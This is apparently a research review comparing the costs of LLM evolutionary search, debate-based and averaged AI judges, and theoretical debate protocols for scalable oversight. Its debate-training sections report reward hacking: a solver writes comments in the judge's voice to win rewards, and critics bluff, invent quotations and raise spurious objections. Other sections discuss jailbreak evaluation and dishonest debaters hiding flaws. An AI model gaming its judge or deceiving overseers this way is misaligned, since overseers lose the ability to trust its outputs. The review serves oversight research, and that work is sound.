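### How much machinery a search needs

Systems such as OpenEvolve combine archives, separate populations and rules for preserving variety. Each of these features adds complexity, and several add text to the prompt. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of such features with more than 3.1 million proposals. The tests used four open models, from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on three problems (circle packing, Heilbronn and one about inequalities), giving 12 pairs of model and problem.

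The baseline keeps only the best program found so far and asks the model for several edits to it in each round. This is still evolutionary search, with a population of one, so the experiment tests the components that the more complex versions add, not whether editing an existing program works better than writing new ones from scratch. All versions had the same number of proposals for a given problem and model.

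None of the 30 versions was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 pairs. The best one edited a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time and the current best program otherwise. Tested alone, it appeared significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.023), but one or two of 30 versions would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.678. Complete OpenEvolve-style versions came last. If these systems also use longer prompts, as they did in the IBM runs, they would do even worse in a comparison at equal tokens.

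Gupta and colleagues got a small improvement by spreading the budget over several versions and dropping weak runs. Their best schedule started 12 runs, kept five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three quarters. That costs as much as five complete runs:

(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 5

It averaged 85.75% of the reference scores, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of the baseline. Nearly 90% of the gain came from the Heilbronn problem.

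Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, make a stronger case for simplicity. Their method is almost the same as that baseline, with 64 or 512 edits per round. On circle packing, it reached a total radius of 2.63598308, slightly above the best published result, after 14 rounds of 512 edits. The search took just over four and a half hours on eight H100 processors, or about 36 GPU-hours. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping functions, the method beat AlphaEvolve's result in 12 hours, though another system with a much larger model had done better.

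Hill sampling clearly beat fresh edits to the starting program on circle packing, with equal numbers of responses. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of integers, the methods did not differ significantly, and all scored about 4% below AlphaEvolve. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding larger archives, separate populations and feedback from running the code, but none significantly improved the results. Each method had only three runs, and the team matched the number of responses instead of the number of tokens. Much of the study concerns a different kind of evolution, which makes random changes to the model's weights, so it is not a direct comparison with systems like OpenEvolve.

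In the integer problem, the starting program searched only among integers below 250, while the best known solutions use numbers in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Switching to a different model, telling it about this, and giving its programs more time to run raised the score from 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, warn that a search method can appear better because it received such domain knowledge and the competing methods did not.

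### Which tasks reward a long search

A long search is useful when a good program can be improved repeatedly and the model, writing from scratch, rarely matches the result. Oved and colleagues think Heilbronn is such a task, because editing a good program keeps raising its score. On their other tasks, a fresh attempt by GPT-5 mini was often nearly as good as the result of a long search.

The model has to be good at those edits, which is a different skill from making good first attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that how often a run beat its previous best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's score without search. That is partly true by definition, since a run that keeps improving tends to end up higher. But they also took a model that was good at editing and replaced some of its proposals with those of a model that was worse at editing but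 about equally good at first attempts. On routing and bin-packing tasks, results got steadily worse as the share of replacements grew.

Before running a full search on a new task, a user can compare independent sampling with a short search on the same budget. Five hundred independent samples at 5,000 tokens each use 2.5 million tokens, about half as many as an average run in the IBM study. If the best score among the samples has stopped rising and the short search does no better, a longer search may not help. If the short search is already ahead and still improving, it is probably worth continuing.

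### Cheaper models for most of the work

Using a cheaper model for most proposals also saves money. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90% of rewriting requests to small or inexpensive models, which make local edits. The rest go to a stronger model, which receives good programs of several kinds and is asked to propose one of a new kind. LEVI also starts from a varied set of programs instead of a single one. Its archive keeps only the best program of each kind, so near-copies from the small models do little harm.

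LEVI beat the best published scores on six of seven systems tasks. It cost $4.50 on most of the tasks, while searches with frontier models cost $15 to $30, or 3.3 to 6.7 times as much. On transaction scheduling, it cost $12.50 compared with $20, a saving of 37.5%.

The claim that LEVI is up to 15 times as sample-efficient as other systems comes from a separate test on transaction scheduling, in which every system used the same small model and 750 evaluations. LEVI passed the other systems' final scores after about 50 evaluations. This is a best case, based on three runs per system and measured in evaluations instead of tokens. Using a small model explains little of the advantage, because every system used one. Removing the varied starting programs lowered LEVI's final score from 68.3 to 62.8 on this task and from 50.2 to 42.3 on another.

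The stronger model helped only on some tasks. On transaction scheduling with a 50-cent budget, LEVI scored 67.4 without it and 64.7 with it. On balancing load between processors, the stronger model raised the score from 57.2 to 63.9, because the small model kept producing programs with the same structure.

Luo and colleagues divide the work by time instead. In their system, RelayEvolve, a cheap model first explores several runs in short blocks. The program keeps a small bank of candidates that are good and different from each other, and measures how much each block improves the bank. When several blocks in a row add little, or the cheap model's share of the budget runs out, the strong model takes over the best set of candidates and spends the remaining money improving them. By default, the system reserves 85% of the budget for the strong model.

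The case for this order is that the cheap model achieved 82% to 101% of the strong model's improvement in the first 20 generations. Its tokens cost a quarter as much for input and a sixth as much for output. At equal dollar budgets, RelayEvolve had the highest average score in 11 of 12 settings, but the size of the lead varied:

| Task, full budget | Cheap model only | Strong model only | Random mix of the two | RelayEvolve |
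|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in a square | 2.321 | 2.445 | 2.456 | 2.536 |
| Circles in a rectangle | 2.265 | 2.347 | 2.357 | 2.362 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,874 | 3,722 | 3,818 | 3,943 |
| PRISM | 26.244 | 26.104 | 26.202 | 26.248 |

Only the first row shows a clear gain over every alternative, and each average comes from only three runs. The cheap model alone beat the strong one on two of the four tasks, and it cost less than half as much as a full search with the strong model, so it makes sense to try the cheap model alone first.

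Luo and colleagues also tested LEVI's way of dividing requests between models and got poor results, including the lowest average on PRISM. But they ran every method on the same search software and with their own pair of models. If that setup left out LEVI's varied starting programs and special archive, the results are better evidence about dividing requests between models than about LEVI as a whole.

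### When scoring is the expensive part

All these comparisons depend on scoring being cheap. Suppose a fresh attempt costs one unit to write and a rewrite costs six. Adding the same scoring cost to both changes the ratio:

| Cost of scoring one candidate | Cost of a rewrite relative to a fresh attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.05 |

When scoring takes much more compute than generating proposals, it matters little that independent sampling uses fewer tokens per proposal, and comparing methods at equal numbers of proposals is roughly fair. Evolution does slightly better in this comparison than at equal tokens, leading by 31% to 33% on Heilbronn instead of 23% to 28%. Using more compute to generate each proposal also makes sense in this case, as it did in *Debate2Create*.

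Designs that save money by making many cheap proposals are less attractive when each proposal takes long to evaluate. Tanveer acknowledges that LEVI can need more evaluations and may be a poor choice when each one takes hours, as when it involves training a model. Luo and colleagues limit every search to 200 generations for a similar reason, even if there is money left for more model calls.

Scoring also uses the most compute in searches for better prompts, as in EvoPrompt. LEVI reduces this compute by testing prompts on a small subset of the examples. To choose this subset, it first tests its varied starting prompts on all the examples, then adds one example at a time. It favors examples that preserve the full set's ranking of the prompts, separate good prompts from bad ones, and don't duplicate examples already chosen.

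On four sets of prompt-writing tasks, LEVI used an average of 2,191 test answers, compared with 4,985 for GEPA, a leading prompt optimiser. Their average scores were close: 62.0 for LEVI and 61.3 for GEPA. LEVI did much better on one set, about the same on another and two to three points worse on the other two. LEVI tests prompts on chosen examples but returns to the full set for the late stages of selection, to guard against prompts that do well only on those examples.

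## Experiments with debate as a judge of AI outputs

When researchers gave debate and voting equal budgets on question answering, debate rarely did better. A judge has a different task, which is to decide whether to accept an existing answer. A critic can point out a flaw for the judge to check, while asking the same judge again may only repeat its mistake. Using debate to judge outputs goes back at least to 2023, when Chan and colleagues had agents debate the quality of written texts in a system called ChatEval. In DEEVO, debates guided the search better than single verdicts did, but took 2.8 times as many calls. Few experiments compare debate with the judge alone on the same budget.

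### A critic, a defender and a judge

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tested debate on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. They put 100 harmful requests to 11 models, either plainly or through one of 11 attack methods, and collected 11,100 responses. A person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model each scored every response from 1 (safe) to 10 (completely unsafe). If the highest and lowest scores were more than two points apart, two more people reviewed the response. The resulting benchmark is called HAJailBench.

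The judging system runs in four steps:

1. A screening step passes obvious refusals as safe.
2. The model removes noise from the response and picks the five safety aspects that matter most for it.
3. A critic argues that the response is unsafe and a defender replies, for up to a set number of rounds. They stop early if they agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves.
4. A judge reads the exchange and gives the final score.

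Lin and colleagues compare the judge's safe or unsafe verdicts with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if the judge and the humans had each labelled at random in their usual proportions. If both call 30% of responses unsafe, which is roughly the human rate here, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). Agreeing 90% of the time would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.76.

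With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in every role, the results were:

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0.571 | $124 |
| One round | 0.696 | $287 |
| Two rounds | 0.714 | $360 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 | $413 |
| Four rounds | 0.726 | $436 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 | $466 |
| Single GPT-4o verdict | 0.759 | $903 |

If 30% of responses were unsafe, three rounds of debate would raise agreement from about 82% to 89%. The first round provides 77% of that gain with 56% of the extra computation. Later rounds add less computation even though the transcript keeps growing, presumably because many debates have already stopped. The slight fall in kappa after three rounds could be chance, since each value has a sampling error of about 0.007 even if all the responses are independent.

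Three rounds of debate came close to GPT-4o at 46% of its cost. Judging the whole benchmark would cost about $4.60 with debate and $10 with GPT-4o. These prices date from July and August 2025, and the GPT-4o version from November 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to which judge is better value now. GPT-4o may also have had a small advantage, because its scores helped decide which human labels were rechecked, so mistakes it shared with the first annotator were more likely to remain.

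Nobody tested whether $413 per million responses was better spent on debate or on a vote among several verdicts. That sum would buy three verdicts per response from the version without debate, at $0.000124 each, or six from a simpler judge that scored 0.520 at half that price. The closest comparison in the experiment is JailJudge, an earlier system in which several judging agents vote. With the same model, it cost $430 per million responses and scored 0.555, lower than a single verdict from Lin and colleagues' own system. JailJudge is therefore a poor substitute for a vote among good verdicts, and beating it at about the same cost shows little about debate.

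### Asking one judge several times

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how much a single judge gains from the cheaper methods missing from HAJailBench. They used RewardBench 2, in which each question comes with four responses, one of them correct. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the correct one gets the highest score with no tie. They tried averaging eight scores for each response, and adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for that type of question, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument are valid.

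| Judge | Scores per response | Added sentence | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores cost about five times as much as one, rather than eight times, because the estimates include the cost of the prompt only once. The small models gained the most from averaging. With the added sentence, eight scores from Haiku beat a single score from GPT-5.4 by 14 points and cost only 30% more.

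Some of the gain comes from the rule that a tie for first place counts as a failure. With one whole-number score per response, GPT-5.4 had such ties on 20.4% of questions. Averaging eight scores cut that to 4.5%. Breaking ties at random would have recovered some of those failures without extra model calls.

The first three scores gave about 70% of the benefit of averaging, and the debate budget in HAJailBench would have covered three verdicts. A vote among them might therefore have closed a good part of the gap between 0.571 and 0.733. The two tests are too different to say how much, since one involves picking the best of four responses and the other deciding whether a single response is unsafe. Lail and Markham did not test debate, and they switched off the models' reasoning, which might have reduced the noise in a single score but would have used more compute.

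Averaging has a limit that suggests where a critic could do better. Suppose a judge overrates a flawed response by b points on average, and its scores also vary randomly with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of an average over k scores is

b² + s²/k

If the judge's bias b and the standard deviation s of its scores are both one point, the expected squared error is 2 with one score and 1.125 with the average of eight. Averaging more scores reduces the noise but not the bias, so the error never falls below 1. A critic can reduce the bias by pointing out a flaw the judge missed, or increase it by misleading the judge.

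Calling a critic only for responses that are hard for the judge would save money, but the spread of the judge's scores does not identify those responses well. Lail and Markham found that the spread distinguished wrong judgments from right ones with an AUC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sending responses with widely spread scores to a stronger model did no better than averaging scores from the small model at similar cost.

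### Revising unsafe answers

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, matched budgets, though on a task related to judging. Their agents answer harmful prompts, discuss each other's answers for three rounds and revise them. The safety classifier LlamaGuard then counts how many answers are unsafe. In the best version, an extra agent questions the others about their assumptions. Another version also stores lessons from earlier failures and adds the relevant ones to later prompts.

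These are the shares of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of direct requests for harmful content, for two groups of three small open models:

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each agent revises alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate among peers | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Each agent revises alone, using written safety rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
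| Debate with a questioner and stored lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% |

Revising with written rules, which Asad and colleagues call self-critique, did much better on these prompts than debate without stored lessons. Debate did better on CoSafe, a set of less direct prompts in the form of conversations. Debate with a questioner left 4.5% and 5.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 8.1% and 11.2% for self-critique.

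Asad and colleagues gave self-critique extra revisions to make the number of output tokens roughly equal, because self-critique produced about 1,350 tokens per turn and debate produced 2,100. Debate still reduced unsafe answers more reliably. One model, Qwen3-8B, needed up to nine revisions to approach what debate reached in three rounds. But self-critique had beaten plain debate on the same prompts, so the stored lessons probably account for much of debate's lead. Counting only output tokens also leaves out the compute used to process the other agents' messages.

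Asad and colleagues also compared debate with independent sampling. When the second group's models each gave five separate answers, using more tokens per agent than the debate, 42.7% of the answers were unsafe on average. All five were unsafe on 29.7% of prompts, nearly the same as debate's 28.9%. Independent sampling could nearly match debate here if a reliable judge picked a safe answer whenever a set contained one.

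All the error rates in the RedDebate comparison depend on LlamaGuard's verdicts, and its reliability is doubtful. Asad and colleagues checked it against human labels on some of their own debates and found it reliable, but on HAJailBench a version of it had a kappa of −0.006, no better than chance. That score may come from how Lin and colleagues converted its output to their scale.

Stopping a debate as soon as every agent gave a safe answer cut the number of responses by 46%. It also removed some later failures that the system could have learned from. When Asad and colleagues rebuilt the stored lessons without those failures, the error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. Some agents began with cautious answers and gave unsafe ones only when questioned. This is a drawback when debate is meant to improve an answer, but useful when it is meant to find a model's weaknesses.

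### One critique or a full debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with a judge more directly. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In a debate, a critic that uses the same strong model first decides whether it agrees with the solution. The proposer and critic then make two speeches each. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution unopposed. Hidden tests and known answers show whether the judge is right.

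The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the two verdicts, correct and incorrect. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that the judge identifies). Because both verdicts count equally, a judge can't do well by approving everything.

Debate improved macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs of models and had no significant effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

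In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis. They recommend testing the critic and judge on a sample of the intended task before paying for debates.

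The speeches after the critic's first statement added nothing. For the programming problems, with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic, the results were:

| What the judge reads | Calls after the solution | Macro-F1, 35B judge | Macro-F1, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 1 | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 3 | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 2 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
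| Full debate | 6 | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The call counts are derived from the procedure and include the judge's verdict. One critique can replace the full debate and uses a third of the calls. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases.

A stronger judge provides most of the benefit of a critic. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter one raised the solution-only score by 0.140, about three quarters of what the critique had added for the smaller judge. The larger judge also uses less compute, because a critique requires a call to the large model as well as one to the small judge. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 with the larger judge. Removing some instructions to be sceptical from the smaller judge's prompt raised its consultancy score from 0.692 to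 0.774 with no extra compute.

In the three pairs that gained, the accuracy of judges who saw the critique was within three points of the critic's own. Someone who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. Debate is meant for overseers who do not trust the critic, but the critics in this experiment were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. The results show that a weak judge can use a stronger model's honest opinion, but they do not show how well it copes with a critic trying to mislead it.

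Elasky and colleagues partly equalise compute in a preliminary test on the programming problems, in which two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, two consultants scored 0.717, not significantly better than the 0.695 for one. With a smaller judge, adding the second consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. More one-sided advocacy therefore does not replace a critic. The test does not include several independent verdicts on the same solution, which worked very well for Lail and Markham, and it leaves out the puzzles.

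### Debate as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. If the reward comes from an AI judge, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used known answers to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward.

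The experiment compared three formats. In the one-turn format, the judge saw only the solution. The two-turn format added a critique, and the three-turn format also added the solver's rebuttal. The same model played solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

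With one turn, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it used this trick in about 90% of its responses. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critique, the judge stayed close to its initial reliability for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

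The peak was only slightly higher with a critique (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because someone who lacks the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

Debate used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable. This may exaggerate debate's advantage, because slower learning could also delay reward hacking. The lower rate would not by itself explain the higher peak.

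For a second comparison, the team weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words:

| Judge | Which format kept the judge reliable longest |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two turns better than one; no benefit from a third in preliminary runs |
| Weakened | Three turns better than two, and two better than one |

Accuracy was nearly the same with the weakened judge and three turns as with the standard judge and two. An extra turn from the stronger model can therefore replace some of the judge's reasoning. Which option uses less compute depends on how long the rebuttal and its hidden reasoning are compared with eight longer judgments. Kenton and colleagues do not estimate the compute for either option.

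Each reward requires one, two or three generations by the model in training, plus eight votes, for a total of nine, ten or 11 calls. By this count, a debate reward takes only slightly more compute than an ordinary one, but debate also uses part of each batch to train the critic. For every question, the program picks one turn at random to train, writes any earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn and completes the debate from each one.

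Suppose it samples K versions each time. In the two-turn format, a question that trains the solution takes 2K generations, and one that trains the critique takes K + 1. Both come up equally often, so for every K trained solutions the program makes 3K + 1 generations and collects 16K votes. With three turns, the corresponding totals are 6K + 3 and 24K. For each solution that contributes to training, this works out as:

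| Format | Generations | Judge votes | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| With critique | about 3 | 16 | about 19 |
| With critique and rebuttal | about 6 | 24 | about 30 |

Debate therefore takes about twice as many calls per trained solution with two turns, and more than three times as many with three. However, training the critique may also improve the shared model in other ways. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak.

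Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate uses extra compute, and they do not equalise compute across methods. Running the one-turn baseline for longer would not have helped, because its accuracy was already falling. The extra compute could have gone to more votes per solution or to a stronger judge. More votes would probably have helped little, because the solver was exploiting the judge's consistent mistakes. A stronger judge is the more serious alternative, but the experiment does not include one. Having the judge choose between two solutions and making the solver write in short numbered steps both use less compute than debate, but both did worse than the baseline.

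The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic still bluffed and invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

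The two studies support different amounts of debate for routine oversight. A single verdict on a finished answer needs one critique at most, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from further speeches. In training, where the solver adapts to the judge over many steps, a rebuttal was worth adding when the judge was weak. Both studies used tasks with definite right answers, so neither shows how well a judge would do on questions of value or research quality, where overseers most need help.

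### Human judges and model judges

Debate may help human judges more than it helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were several language models and, across five experiments, 507 people. They chose a statement before and after the debate, to measure whether it moved them toward the true one.

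| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after one-sided consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate improved human judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.028), but the percentages fit a group of only 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. The design aimed for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which keeps the starting accuracy low. Even so, accuracy after the debate was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

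GPT-5.2's improvement is statistically significant, while Sonnet 4's decline falls just short of significance. In most of the other settings, models showed no gain from debate comparable to people's. Both of these models were already far more accurate before reading a debate than people were after reading one, so they had less to learn from it and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. People's larger gain is therefore no reason to expect them to be better judges than the models.

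A debater could learn to exploit several biases in judges, including people's existing beliefs. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggests that varied juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven judges. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result, but it multiplies total reading time by the number of judges.

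None of the group methods significantly improved the models' accuracy, even with more judges. This seems to contradict Lail and Markham, whose model judges gained up to 19 points from averaging. The most likely explanation is that errors by Lail and Markham's judges were largely random, while the models in this experiment shared mistaken beliefs, which voting cannot correct.

Letting judges discuss a case before deciding can make their verdicts worse. In groups without much diversity, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse groups, they gave up wrong answers more often. An overseer who pays for several model judges may therefore get better verdicts by using different models than by adding copies of one, and should collect the judges' verdicts before letting them read each other's.

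## Proofs about the cost of judging a debate

Theoretical work on judge-mediated debate studies how little the judge can do and still reach the right verdict every time, whereas experiments with debate as a judge measure how often the verdict is right. Because the judge may be a human expert, the theory treats the judge's effort as scarce and allows the models to do extra work to reduce it.

Irving and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in 2018. Their judge is a program whose running time grows polynomially with the length n of the question, for example as n² or n³. Alone, it can answer only questions that can be solved in that time. If two debaters argue in front of it for polynomially many turns, and both play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class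 includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. But a polynomial-time judge may have to read the whole debate, which could be far too long for a person.

### One step out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, for the honest debater to be able to win whatever the opponent does. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones, and the measure does not include the length of the debate.

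Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer. Each gate combines two bits into one; an AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired, but the judge has no time to run it. Alice argues that the output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes s bits.
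2. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the final output, he points to that instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob chose, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits: the gate's value and its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the value is wrong or if he has pointed to a final output of 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the right answer is 0 and Alice is honest, every value she writes follows from its inputs, so Bob has no error to point to. If the right answer is 1, Alice can only reach a final output of 0 by writing at least one wrong value, because evaluating every gate correctly on the question gives 1. Wherever she puts the error, Bob can find it by running the circuit himself.

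The judge therefore reads log₂(s) + 3 bits:

| Gates in the circuit | Bits Alice writes | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 1,024 | 13 |
| 2²⁰ | 1,048,576 | 23 |
| 2³⁰ | about 1.1 billion | 33 |

Doubling the computation doubles Alice's work but adds only one bit to what the judge reads. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits, and 20 of them only give the location of the disputed gate. Software could look up that gate, so a human judge would have to think about only one step.

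A second protocol in the same paper needs much less writing. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns pointing to the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the question itself. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit, plus the bit of the question. When the circuit is shallow, this is about as few bits as in cross-examination, but for a circuit with a million gates and a thousand levels, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

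### When the exchange saves money

Cross-examination saves money only if a step costs more for the judge to check than for a model to compute. If each debater runs the whole computation once and a human check costs a thousand times as much as a model step, checking all 2²⁰ steps by hand would cost as much as about a billion model steps. The debate would cost as much as about 2.1 million model steps, or about 1/500 of that.

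If the judge is a model that costs the same per step as the debaters, the debate costs twice as much as having the judge do the whole computation. In most experiments the judge is a smaller model that costs less per step than the debaters, so the debate costs more than twice as much. Debate can still make the judge more accurate, but these proofs give no reason to expect it to make judging cheaper.

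### Logarithmic reading for hard problems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a fixed reference table of polynomial size for each question length. So if a reasonably fast judge can decide a problem through a debate of reasonable length, a judge who reads almost none of the debate can decide it too.

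The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. The debaters first hold the ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in one step. The real judge checks only that step. Repeating this procedure can't keep reducing how much the judge reads, because each repetition adds three bits to read.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits in the question, the judge must read about 20 of them. Choosing bits at random lowers this number by at most about three.

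Judging a debate on a million-bit question takes at least 20 queries, and the upper bound depends on the size of the computation. The paper's conclusion that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic. If the circuit has n³ gates, the theorem guarantees a verdict with 63 queries, and nobody knows whether fewer would be enough. Proving that some problem with easily checked solutions needs at least log₂(n) + 6 queries would show that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for such a problem is only about 5n gates.

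### What the debaters pay

These results put no limit on the debaters' computation. Irving and colleagues assumed optimal play because they wanted to show what a judge could verify in principle, but for some problems optimal play takes an impractical amount of computation.

Suppose the debaters disagree about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They split that half the same way, and after 100 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. To state the first midpoint honestly, Alice has to run 2⁹⁹ steps. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take about 20,000 years, while a dishonest debater could make up a midpoint immediately.

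In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T for a computation of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The protocol again uses cross-examination, but some steps can now require human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair. During training, the debaters predict what people would say about these steps, and real people judge only the disputed one, so the number of human judgments per debate stays constant as the task gets longer.

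In deployment, the two models still debate, but without human judges. The user gets Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Routine use therefore takes no human time, but a second model must check every answer.

A constant can still be very large. People disagree, so a more realistic version of the protocol treats each judgment as a probability. In one example, a model is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and it excludes a study because it predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw. If the other model objects, the judge polls raters to see whether the fraction is close to three quarters. The proof uses

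192 × (150K)² × ln(100)

samples, where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the judgments. With K = 1, this comes to about 20 million human judgments for one disputed step, and with K = 2 to about 80 million.

The number is so large because the proof requires the stated fraction to be accurate to within a sixth of a percentage point. A much looser match would do in practice, and a hundred raters are enough to estimate a fraction to within about ten points, but the number would still depend on K. The protocol takes less human work than checking every step only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, so it is poorly suited to tasks in which many small shifts in judgment add up to a different answer.

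### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Having the debaters examine only the disputed parts would save a great deal of work, but a dishonest debater could then hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

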